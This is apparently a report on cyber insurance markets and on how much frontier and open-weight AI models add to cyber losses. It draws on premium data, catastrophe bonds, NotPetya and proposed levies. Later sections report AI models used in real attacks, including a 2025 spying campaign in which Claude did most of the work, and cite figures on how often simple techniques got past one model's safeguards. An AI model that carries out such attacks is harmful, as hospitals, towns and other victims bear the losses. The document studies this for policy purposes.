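Insurers have to worry about who buys their policies. Suppose half of all clinics expect to lose $10,000 a year to attacks, the other half expect to lose $30,000, and an insurer can't tell them apart. A premium of $20,000 would cover the claims if every clinic bought a policy. But many of the safer clinics will decide $20,000 is too much, and if they all leave, the premium has to rise to $30,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Questionnaires help by letting the insurer offer safer clinics a lower price.

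Moral hazard starts after the clinic has bought its policy. Suppose $10,000 of monitoring would prevent $18,000 of expected losses. An uninsured clinic would buy it. A clinic whose policy pays two thirds of every loss would save only $6,000, so it would not. But the insurer would save the other $12,000, and could offer a $5,000 discount to clinics that install monitoring. The clinic would then save $11,000 by spending $10,000, and the insurer would still be $7,000 better off.

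This only works if the insurer can check that the monitoring is running. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, an early survey of the field, found that insurers tied premiums to the care clients took, monitored their security, and wrote policies that excluded losses caused by a failure to take reasonable precautions. It is unclear whether insurers do these things often enough to make much difference.

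### Premiums, claims and uninsured losses

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators, collects the best public data on the market. The figures below for 2020 to 2024 come from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The figure for 2025 comes from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026).

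| Year | US cyber premiums | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | $4.07 billion | +21.1% |
| **2021** | $6.54 billion | +61.0% |
| **2022** | $9.69 billion | +48.0% |
| **2023** | $9.84 billion | +1.6% |
| **2024** | $9.14 billion | −7.1% |
| **2025** | $9.46 billion | +3.5% |

The jump in 2021 followed a surge in ransomware, which locks victims' computers until they pay. Insurers had charged too little for this risk, so they raised prices sharply. Insurance Insider US's *Cyber prices surge in Q3* quotes an executive of the broker Marsh McLennan on a 90% increase in rates. NAIC's figures show a similar rise. In 2021 the number of policies sold by American-based insurers fell by 6.8% while their total premiums rose by 75%, so the average policy cost about 88% more than a year earlier. Some of the organisations that dropped out presumably couldn't afford the new price.

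High prices attracted more insurers, and competition brought prices down. By the first quarter of 2026, American prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, even though claims rose 20% in 2025, to 56,323. The loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims, rose from 48.7% to 53%, its highest since the ransomware surge. That still leaves 47 cents of each premium dollar for expenses and profit. But third-party claims take years to settle, and Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that they are growing by 30%, so the final losses may be worse.

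American insurers had 5.84 million cyber policies in force in 2025, but many provide little cover. In 2024, 55% were endorsements, which add a few paragraphs of cyber cover to another policy. Endorsements brought in only 4% of premiums, or about $120 a year each.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of cyber losses that is uninsured. Beinsure's *US cybercrime losses reach $21 bn as cyber insurance adoption lags* (2026) reports nearly $21 billion of American cybercrime losses in 2025 and low uptake of insurance among smaller firms. Insurers paid out far less than that, but the difference doesn't measure the uninsured share, because the total includes individuals' losses to investment fraud. The uninsured share is clearer for single events. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, and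 that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Those companies can afford insurance, so the insured share is probably lower among towns and clinics.

### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Woods and Moore wrote in 2019, before the worst of the ransomware losses. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, who decide whom to insure and at what price. They also reviewed other researchers' findings from application forms, regulatory filings and claims.

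Insurers did ask about security, but often superficially. One study of 44 application forms found only basic questions about technical systems, and 45% of the pricing formulas filed with American regulators did not include information security at all. Large clients often answered questions by phone instead of filling in a form.

Discounts were small. One underwriter said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Even a 10% discount on a $10,000 premium would save a clinic $1,000, while monitoring might cost ten times as much. Woods and Moore suggest that discounts this small do little to encourage organisations to make much larger investments in security.

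Insurance contracts seldom required clients to maintain their security, contrary to what the earlier survey suggested. Woods and Moore found one prominent exception. An insurer refused to cover a hospital company that had left factory settings unchanged and run software that no longer received fixes, though the company had said otherwise on its application. People in the industry usually thought the company's broker should have negotiated the security requirements out of the contract.

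Competition explains much of this. An insurer that demanded better security would have lost business to one that didn't, because brokers steered clients to the insurers that asked the fewest questions. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain little by finding a client a cheaper policy with stricter requirements.

The ransomware losses changed this for a while. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that the losses "shattered this equilibrium" and gave an opening to insurers that could judge risk well. After 2020 many insurers refused to cover organisations without multi-factor authentication and usable backups. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, found that insurance was doing little to improve security. In its 2023 report on ransomware, RUSI was more positive about insurers' minimum requirements but still thought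 insurers could do more.

Insurers therefore seem able to raise standards when cover is scarce, but scarcity also drives out the organisations with the weakest security and the least money. A town that can't install multi-factor authentication loses its cover, including the response team it would need most, and the insurer doesn't pay for the installation. When cover becomes plentiful again, clients can look for insurers that ask easier questions. Lockton's *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues* reports that insurers were asking more detailed questions about safeguards in 2026, so standards haven't fallen all the way back to their earlier level.

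Insurers' own claims data look more impressive. In 2023 Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with the incidents they later suffered. Organisations that had hardened their computers, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. But an organisation that does this probably has an IT department that does many other things well, so we can't attribute the whole difference to hardening.

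The low claims that insurers advertise among their clients are also weak evidence that their advice works. If an insurer turns away the riskiest half of its applicants, those it accepts will make fewer claims than average even if its advice is useless. Comparing the same clients' claims before and after a new requirement would be more informative, and insurers already have the records to do it.

### A safeguard that no insurer will buy

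Even an insurer that measured risk perfectly would pay for too little protection, because some of the benefit goes to organisations it doesn't insure.

Suppose a safeguard costs $40,000. It cuts a client's expected losses by $30,000 and other firms' by another $30,000, because attackers can no longer reach them through the client's network. The total benefit is $60,000, so the safeguard is worth buying, but the client won't buy it because it would save only $30,000 itself.

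Suppose every firm is insured for all its losses, and the client's insurer has 20% of the market. The safeguard saves the insurer $30,000 on its client and a fifth of the $30,000 saved at other firms, for a total of $36,000. The safeguard costs $40,000, so the insurer won't buy it. Splitting the bill with the client doesn't help, because the client's saving is already included in the $36,000. An insurer needs more than a third of the market before the safeguard is worth buying, because it has to save more than $10,000 at other firms to cover the rest of the price.

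No American cyber insurer has close to that share. The largest in 2024 was Chubb, with 7.9% of premiums among American-based insurers, and it would have saved about $32,400. The five largest together had 30.4%. Merged into one company, they would have saved about $39,100 and still not bought the safeguard. AM Best, a rating agency, expects Zurich to overtake Chubb after buying its rival Beazley, but that won't produce an insurer with a third of the market.

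The example also makes assumptions that favour insurers. Many of the other firms would have no insurance, few policies cover a whole loss, and the client might move to a competitor next year, which would then benefit from the safeguard. Woods and Moore note that an insurer is in principle well placed to take account of risks that spread between clients, but none of the nine underwriters in their study mentioned the idea.

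Some towns can get round this problem by insuring themselves through non-profit pools that they own together, as many American local governments do. If the other organisations at risk were also towns and a pool covered 60% of them, the safeguard would save the pool $48,000, so the pool could pay the full $40,000 and still be $8,000 better off. The argument that organisations should pay for themselves is probably strongest where such pools exist.

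For everyone else, a small subsidy could be enough. In the original example, a government could make the safeguard worthwhile for an insurer with 20% of the market by adding slightly more than $4,000, a tenth of the cost of a full grant. The government could also set minimum security standards for every policy, so that no insurer lost business by insisting on them. Woods and Moore think insurers would probably break competition law if they agreed on such standards among themselves.

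### Paying ransoms

Insurers face a similar temptation over ransoms. Suppose a hospital can pay a gang $200,000 or spend $500,000 rebuilding its systems. Its insurer saves $300,000 if the hospital pays. But the ransom helps the gang attack others, causing, say, $400,000 of losses elsewhere. An insurer with 20% of the market bears at most $80,000 of those losses, so it still prefers to pay, even though society as a whole would lose less if it refused.

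Critics say insurance encourages ransomware, but RUSI's 2023 study found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay ransoms than uninsured ones. The Dutch researcher Tom Meurs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year from 481 attacks, most of them reported to the police, but found that when insured victims did pay, they paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones. Gangs sometimes look for a victim's insurance policy among the stolen files and base their demand on its limit, which may explain part of the difference. Insured victims may also have had more at stake in ways the study couldn't measure.

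Backups made a much larger difference than insurance. In the same data, victims that could restore their systems from backups were about 27 times less likely to pay a ransom.

Fewer victims now pay ransoms. According to NAIC's 2025 report, 64% refused, and the average payment by American clients of the insurance broker Aon fell by 77% in 2024. NAIC also cites a security company's figure that professional negotiators avoid payment in 70% of cases. That company sells negotiation services, and we don't know how many of its clients would have avoided paying without them.

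Gangs have responded by attacking more organisations. *Cygenesis* (2026), a study by Howden Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, counts 8,158 posts in 2025, up from 1,460 in 2020, on the websites where gangs publish or threaten to publish stolen data. Backups don't help with this kind of extortion, because the victim is paying to keep its data private and has only the gang's promise to delete it.

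### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never have more than 25, so it could operate safely with $25 million. But if all 1,000 clients run the same program and one flaw could bring them all down, their losses are correlated, and the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Its average loss is still $10 million a year, but a $1 billion loss would bankrupt it.

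NotPetya showed that such losses were possible. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world within hours and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't bring the data back. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, the same one WannaCry had used.

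Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay, because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts by governments. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, since the exclusion didn't plainly apply to a cyberattack on a company far from any battlefield. The remaining parties settled in January 2024.

Insurers then rewrote the exclusion. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. Under that wording, an insurer should still pay if a foreign government disables one town's waterworks, but might not if the attack disables hundreds at once, when towns would most need help.

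The exclusion also requires someone to decide who was responsible for the attack. Weeks after the 2026 attacks on American water systems, investigators had not publicly identified who was responsible, and a utility can't wait months to learn whether it can afford repairs. Many policies have a separate exclusion for failures of public infrastructure, so a café that closes because the water is off may be uninsured regardless of who attacked the utility.

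### Jaguar Land Rover

An attack on one company can cause losses at many others. On September 1, 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that measures such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance, because it had not completed a deal before the attack.

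The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan so that JLR could keep paying its suppliers. The guarantee will cost taxpayers nothing if JLR repays the loan. But other large companies will have noticed that JLR got public support without having paid an insurance premium.

Insurance would have covered only some of the damage. Attackers hit the retailer Marks & Spencer a few months before JLR. It expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million, and received £100 million from its insurers. A policy covering JLR would also have done little for a small company that makes JLR's door handles. Business-interruption cover usually pays when an attack disables a firm's own computers or those of a supplier, but seldom when a customer stops ordering.

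Those suppliers couldn't have made JLR buy insurance or improve its security. That is the best defence of the guarantee, and a serious objection to leaving these decisions to large companies. A government could warn that any future rescue will carry a fee, with a lower fee for companies that have bought insurance or passed a security test. The company would then pay something for the protection, and its suppliers would still get help.

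### How insurers responded to the 2026 models

If insurers price risk well, the arrival of models such as Mythos should have raised cyber insurance prices, but it had barely done so by the autumn. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported in October that warnings from JPMorgan's chief executive had not affected what insurers charged. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) gives the broker Marsh's figures for July to September. Cyber rates fell by 4% worldwide, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, but were flat in the United States after a long decline.

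Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, became cheaper too. Howden Re's *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026) reports that prices for cover arranged mid-year fell by close to 20% after allowing for changes in risk. Reinsurers bear much of the risk of correlated losses, so if any insurers raised prices in advance, one would expect reinsurers to do so.

Perhaps insurers think the danger is exaggerated. In *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026), Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, argues that the media "tends to blow this stuff up" and that defenders have the advantage. Insurers also sell most cyber policies one year at a time, so they don't have to charge now for attacks they expect in 2028. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September.

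Howden Re offers a less flattering explanation for low prices, which is that too many insurers are competing for too few clients. It compares cyber cover with the insurance that protects company directors from lawsuits, where prices kept falling through several years of losses because the claims took so long to appear. It expects AI to make attacks more frequent and more of the losses to come from slow third-party claims. If so, prices could stay too low for years and then jump, as they did in 2021, and a town couldn't rely on them when planning its security.

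Insurers have changed their terms more than their prices. Marsh found them looking more closely at AI-related risks, and some now exclude AI losses. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, interviews Erin Kenneally, who believes insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a study for the research institute RAND in which Romanosky and Robinson found that some insurers exclude AI losses in their filings but most have taken no position.

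These exclusions cover AI losses in general, and many seem meant for a client's own use of AI, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. If criminals used a model to help them attack a hospital, the hospital would normally make the same claim as for any other cyberattack. But if its policy excludes any loss "arising from" AI, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies, and the hospital might have to go to court to find out. Regulators could prevent that simply by requiring policies to state whether they cover AI-assisted attacks.

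### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Insurers can pass some of the risk of a correlated loss to investors through catastrophe bonds. For example, investors might put $100 million into a safe account for three years, and the insurer might pay them 10% a year on top of the interest. If a cyber event causes losses above an agreed level, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

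Investors have charged a lot to take on cyber catastrophe risk. The cyber bonds that Howden Re lists pay between 7% and 13.25% a year above interest, though the modelled expected loss is no more than about 2.5% a year. Nobody has much experience of cyber catastrophes, so investors presumably don't trust the models. The market for cyber bonds is also small. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) puts it at roughly 1.4% of a $63 billion market, or about $880 million. By one industry estimate, NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, more than three times that amount.

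Catastrophe bonds don't pay for anything before an attack. But investors look at the quality of an insurer's clients before buying its bonds, which gives the insurer a slight reason to choose careful clients.

A government backstop is a promise to pay insured losses above a set level. The usual model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks led insurers to stop covering terrorism. The government helps once an attack causes $200 million of insured losses. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its premiums in the relevant lines, and the government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a national cap of $100 billion. An insurer with $500 million of premiums and $600 million of losses would pay the first $100 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $200 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

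The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act already applies to some cyber policies, but only if officials certify the attack as terrorism, and they may well decide a criminal gang's attack doesn't qualify. The act expires at the end of 2027, so Congress will soon have a chance to consider a cyber version.

Woods and Moore advise against a government backstop for cyber insurance until there is evidence that insurers are refusing to sell enough cover. Terrorism cover had disappeared when Congress created a backstop for it, whereas the problem with cyber insurance in 2019 was that too few organisations wanted it, which a backstop doesn't fix. Falling prices suggest that ordinary cyber cover is still plentiful. But since 2023 insurers have stopped covering the worst state-backed attacks, so there is now a better argument for a backstop that covers only those.

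Insurers pay nothing in advance for the terrorism backstop. The government recovers some of its costs afterwards through a charge on policyholders. A similar cyber backstop would therefore fund no defence before an attack, and it might make insurers less careful about whom they cover. Congress could reduce the risk of careless coverage by backing only policies that require tested backups and prompt software updates. It could also charge a yearly fee and spend it on safeguards that no single insurer would buy because too much of the benefit would go to others.

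The American nuclear industry has a different arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, which they can pay over several years. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

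The owners pay into this pool only after an accident, but each could lose a lot through another owner's mistake, so they have a strong reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants at the industry's expense and privately grades them. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs.

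A similar pool for cyberattacks might include the largest software, cloud and AI companies. If ten of them each promised up to $1 billion, they could cover losses on the scale of NotPetya. In an ordinary year, this would cost them much less than a levy, and they would have reason to inspect each other's products. However, a nuclear accident happens at a known plant with a known owner, while a cyberattack might pass through one company's operating system and another's cloud service with help from a third company's model. The law would therefore have to define in advance which attacks the pool covered. The inspections might make the products a town buys safer, but the town would still have to pay to replace its old pump controllers.

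## How much of the added risk comes from AI developers

When criminals use one company's AI model to break through another company's software, it isn't obvious how much of the loss to attribute to each company. The answer matters most for a levy or liability rule aimed at AI developers. Such a measure is easier to defend if their models cause much of the extra loss and if it falls on the companies responsible.

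Insecure software contributed to losses long before frontier models existed. Closed frontier models, which run only on their developers' servers, have added to the danger, and so have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who are beyond the reach of an American levy.

### One loss with several causes

Suppose criminals use a model to break into a clinic through a flaw that the clinic could have fixed a year ago, and they wouldn't have tried without the model. The attack needed both the flaw and the model, so no calculation can divide the loss into fair shares. It is more useful to estimate how much smaller losses would be without closed models, which depends on what attackers would have used instead.

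Suppose AI adds 100 attacks in a year. Attackers use open-weight models in 60 of them and closed models in the other 40. An open-weight model could have done the same work in 30 of those 40, and only 10 required a closed frontier model. Without closed models, there would have been only 10 fewer attacks.

Old flaws probably explain a lot of the actual losses. Britain's NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses exploited in the recent AI-assisted attacks. Sanabria (2026) writes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that by September he had seen no increase in attacks through zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. He guesses that flaws several years old give opportunistic criminals plenty to exploit.

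Attackers looking for new flaws don't always need the newest model. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to rediscover bugs that Anthropic's Mythos had found. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers can find many such bugs without models like Mythos. But Provos is an expert and wrote software to direct the models' work. Frontier models may matter mainly because they let less skilled people get similar results.

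Old flaws don't account for all of the added risk, and many of them drew little attention for years. AI also creates danger where no owner has been slow to install a fix. Software makers sometimes publish a fix before they ship the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Ordinary users of those releases could not have installed the fix any sooner.

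### How far behind open-weight models are

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) used an index that combines several cybersecurity tests into one score to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in mid-October, scored 160. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), or about six or seven months behind the best closed models, which had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

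*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general ability instead. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

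In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. On AISI's simulated networks, it only matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. For most of 2025, AISI's private tests had shown a lag of six to ten months.

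| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI, July** | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| **AISI, July** | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| **Lee and Barry, October** | Cybersecurity tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| **Raschka, December** | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Some of the disagreement is about the date at which to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so about two months of Epoch's figure also came after the announcement. Measured at announcement or release, the lag was roughly four to five months in cybersecurity and two in general ability.

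A model can also be good at most things and poor at hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on general ability when it came out in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 had the opposite profile. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, found its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, and its general ability similar to one from December 2025. The gap between Epoch's figure and Raschka's therefore reflects which models were leading that autumn and isn't a rule about cybersecurity.

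The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If this happens with hacking tests, the true lag in cybersecurity is longer than most estimates. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading models.

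All these estimates measure the gap to the best closed model, which isn't necessarily what endangers a waterworks. An attacker can break into a pump controller exposed to the internet with a much weaker model, or without one. For targets like that, open-weight models are probably good enough already, and the best closed models add little risk. The newest models are a greater threat to a bank that fixes known flaws within days. So the developers a levy could reach may contribute least to the losses of the organisations that most need its money.

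### What a six-month lead costs

The losses caused by a developer releasing a capability first depend on how long open-weight models take to match it. Suppose a new capability adds $10 billion a year to the losses from cyberattacks. One closed developer releases it first, and open-weight models match it six months later. If they would have reached it on the same date without that release, the developer's lead accounts for six months of extra losses, or about $5 billion in total. Losses after that would have happened anyway. With a three-month lag, the lead would account for about $2.5 billion.

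Other closed developers may shorten the lead further. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. If a rival catches up in a month, the first developer alone accounts for only about $0.8 billion. That would be a good defence in a lawsuit against one company, but not an argument against a levy on all closed developers, since together they still account for the $5 billion.

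The $5 billion figure is also based on the assumption that criminals can use the closed model freely. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open-weight models. If safeguards and restricted access prevent 80% of the misuse, the lead costs $1 billion. If defenders also use those six months to fix flaws that would later have cost them $1 billion, the lead costs nothing on balance. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to fix flaws.

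However, according to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. If closed developers introduce another $10 billion capability every year, the one-time cost of $5 billion for each lead recurs annually, which would support an annual levy.

A more serious reply is that frontier research speeds up followers. They can read published research, hire people who did the work, and raise money more easily once someone has shown that a capability is possible. They can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If open-weight developers would have needed 18 months without frontier research, closed developers account for 18 months of losses in the example, or $15 billion.

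In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole told Congress that unauthorised distillation lets foreign developers copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

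It is unclear how much of a distilled model's ability comes from distillation. The White House argued in an April memorandum that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing an earlier Z.ai model's hacking ability. If a model outperforms the one it was distilled from, some of its ability must come from its own developer's work.

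Meserole also argues that AI's hacking abilities in 2026 followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%. This suggests that no single company was essential, but because closed developers produced most of the trend, it doesn't show that open-weight developers would have kept to the same schedule without them.

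If distillation does matter, closed developers are partly its victims, and only they can detect customers collecting millions of answers from their models. If a levy gave a discount for tested safeguards, the test could also cover how well a developer prevents distillation.

### What attackers have done with AI

Criminals and governments have both used AI in real attacks. Meserole describes unskilled criminals who profitably built and sold ransomware with a model's help, and groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that used AI agents at every stage of an attack. In autumn 2025 someone deployed malware that, while running, used a general-purpose model to write harmful code.

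Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists larger cases. In the 2025 spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, the model did almost all the work, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in another Asian country. The account of this second case could easily be wrong, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious because it sells cybersecurity services.

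Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), published in September, found that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate attacks and carry out more of them, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) two months later. Both reports cover misuse of Google's own Gemini and of other companies' tools.

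Whether a developer should pay also depends on which model the attacker used. The developer of a closed model keeps records of what its customers ask and can compare them with the traces of a break-in, but nobody keeps such records when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home. The public list of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably exaggerates the share that involved closed models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers private use of open-weight models the bigger danger. Even good records can't show whether the attacker would have succeeded with a different model.

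The release of a strong open-weight model is a rough test of how much risk developers add, because it suddenly gives every criminal the same ability. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he had argued in early autumn that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available to download. He thought even an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up the rise in risk without changing its nature. By October 30, after a rush of critical flaws that people were calling "Black October", he was nervous about this view but largely stood by it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step, since a criminal with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a harmful website.

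The NCSC observed that AI-assisted attacks had climbed since September. That fits the timing of GLM-5.3, and the agency mentioned cheap open models, but new closed models also appeared that autumn, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of them caused the rise.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Developers can fairly ask for credit for attacks that their models prevent. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after getting access to Mythos, according to Uren. Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards had kept American models from helping. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

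In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. He gave three reasons why that might change. AI could carry out whole attacks faster than people can respond. Attackers can tolerate an unreliable model more easily, because a defender's mistake may shut down the hospital it protects. And the most capable models may cost too much for defenders to use everywhere.

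To illustrate the last of these, suppose a thorough check costs $100 per machine. A company with 10,000 machines has to spend $1 million to check them all, while an attacker can check 50 of them for $5,000 and may need only one success. But defenders can share costs in a way that attackers can't, because one fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. Withers, writing before Mythos, concluded that the balance between attackers and defenders is "not predetermined".

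AI may also lower the risk for some defenders and raise it for others. Fixes protect only the people who install them, and attackers can study each fix to find the flaw it repairs. Suppose a widely used program has 100 hidden flaws. Without AI, attackers find 10 of them and exploit them all year, so every user is exposed for 3,650 flaw-days (10 flaws for 365 days each). With AI, the program's maker finds all 100 flaws and publishes the fixes on January 1, but attackers turn every fix into an attack the same day. A bank that installs the fixes two days after they are published is exposed for 200 flaw-days, while a town that takes 180 days is exposed for 18,000.

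In practice attackers wouldn't develop an attack from every fix, but the town ends up worse off if they exploit more than 20 of the 100. Ament and colleagues' Firefox attacks cost $1,000 each. At that price, attackers could develop 21 for about $21,000 and use them against every town that was slow to update. Frontier models could therefore reduce losses overall while increasing them for under-resourced defenders. A bank's savings don't compensate a town for its losses, so a fall in total losses wouldn't settle what developers owe.

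### Who should pay if the cause stays uncertain

Uncertainty weakens the principle that whoever causes a cost should bear it, but even a small share of the damage would justify a small levy. Withers cites estimates that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage worldwide each year. If the figure is $300 billion, closed models would need to cause only a third of 1% of it to justify a levy of $1 billion a year. A levy of $50 billion would need far better evidence. A levy based on causal share should probably shrink if the lag keeps shortening.

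Lawsuits need stronger proof, because a court has to connect one company with one victim. In 1980 California's supreme court relaxed this requirement for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that later harmed the daughters. Most of the women couldn't show which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from manufacturers according to market share. A similar rule would be hard to apply to AI, because models differ from one another, unlike the pills, nobody counts how often people run a downloaded model, and a hospital would struggle to collect Z.ai's share. Withers recommends that the federal government clarify what reasonable care means for frontier developers. Courts could then judge a company's conduct without estimating its share of all cybercrime.

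The principle that whoever can prevent an attack most cheaply should pay still works fairly well, because it doesn't require anyone to divide the blame. Under this principle, developers of closed models should pay to prevent misuse by their own customers, but not misuse of a downloaded open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models have made limits on closed ones largely pointless. When attackers use open-weight models, the software maker or the owner of the exposed machine can usually prevent the attack most cheaply.

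Who can afford to pay and who benefits don't depend on who caused the risk. If legislators can't agree on the cause, they could still charge AI developers because those companies can afford it. Legislators would then have to explain why banks and oil companies, which can also afford it, shouldn't pay too.

### What would settle the question

Uren says governments should find out how many zero-days each new model uncovers, how severe they are, whether software makers fix them, and what older and open-weight models could have found. He wrote this in May to argue against hasty regulation, but the same data would help set a levy.

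Governments also need better records of attacks. For each serious break-in, investigators should record how old the flaw was, whether a fix was available, what the attack cost the victim, and, if known, which model the attackers used. Computers that police seize from criminals would be especially useful because they may show how often criminals run open-weight models. The national breach-tracking system that CSIS proposed could hold these records and should report losses separately for large companies and small public bodies.

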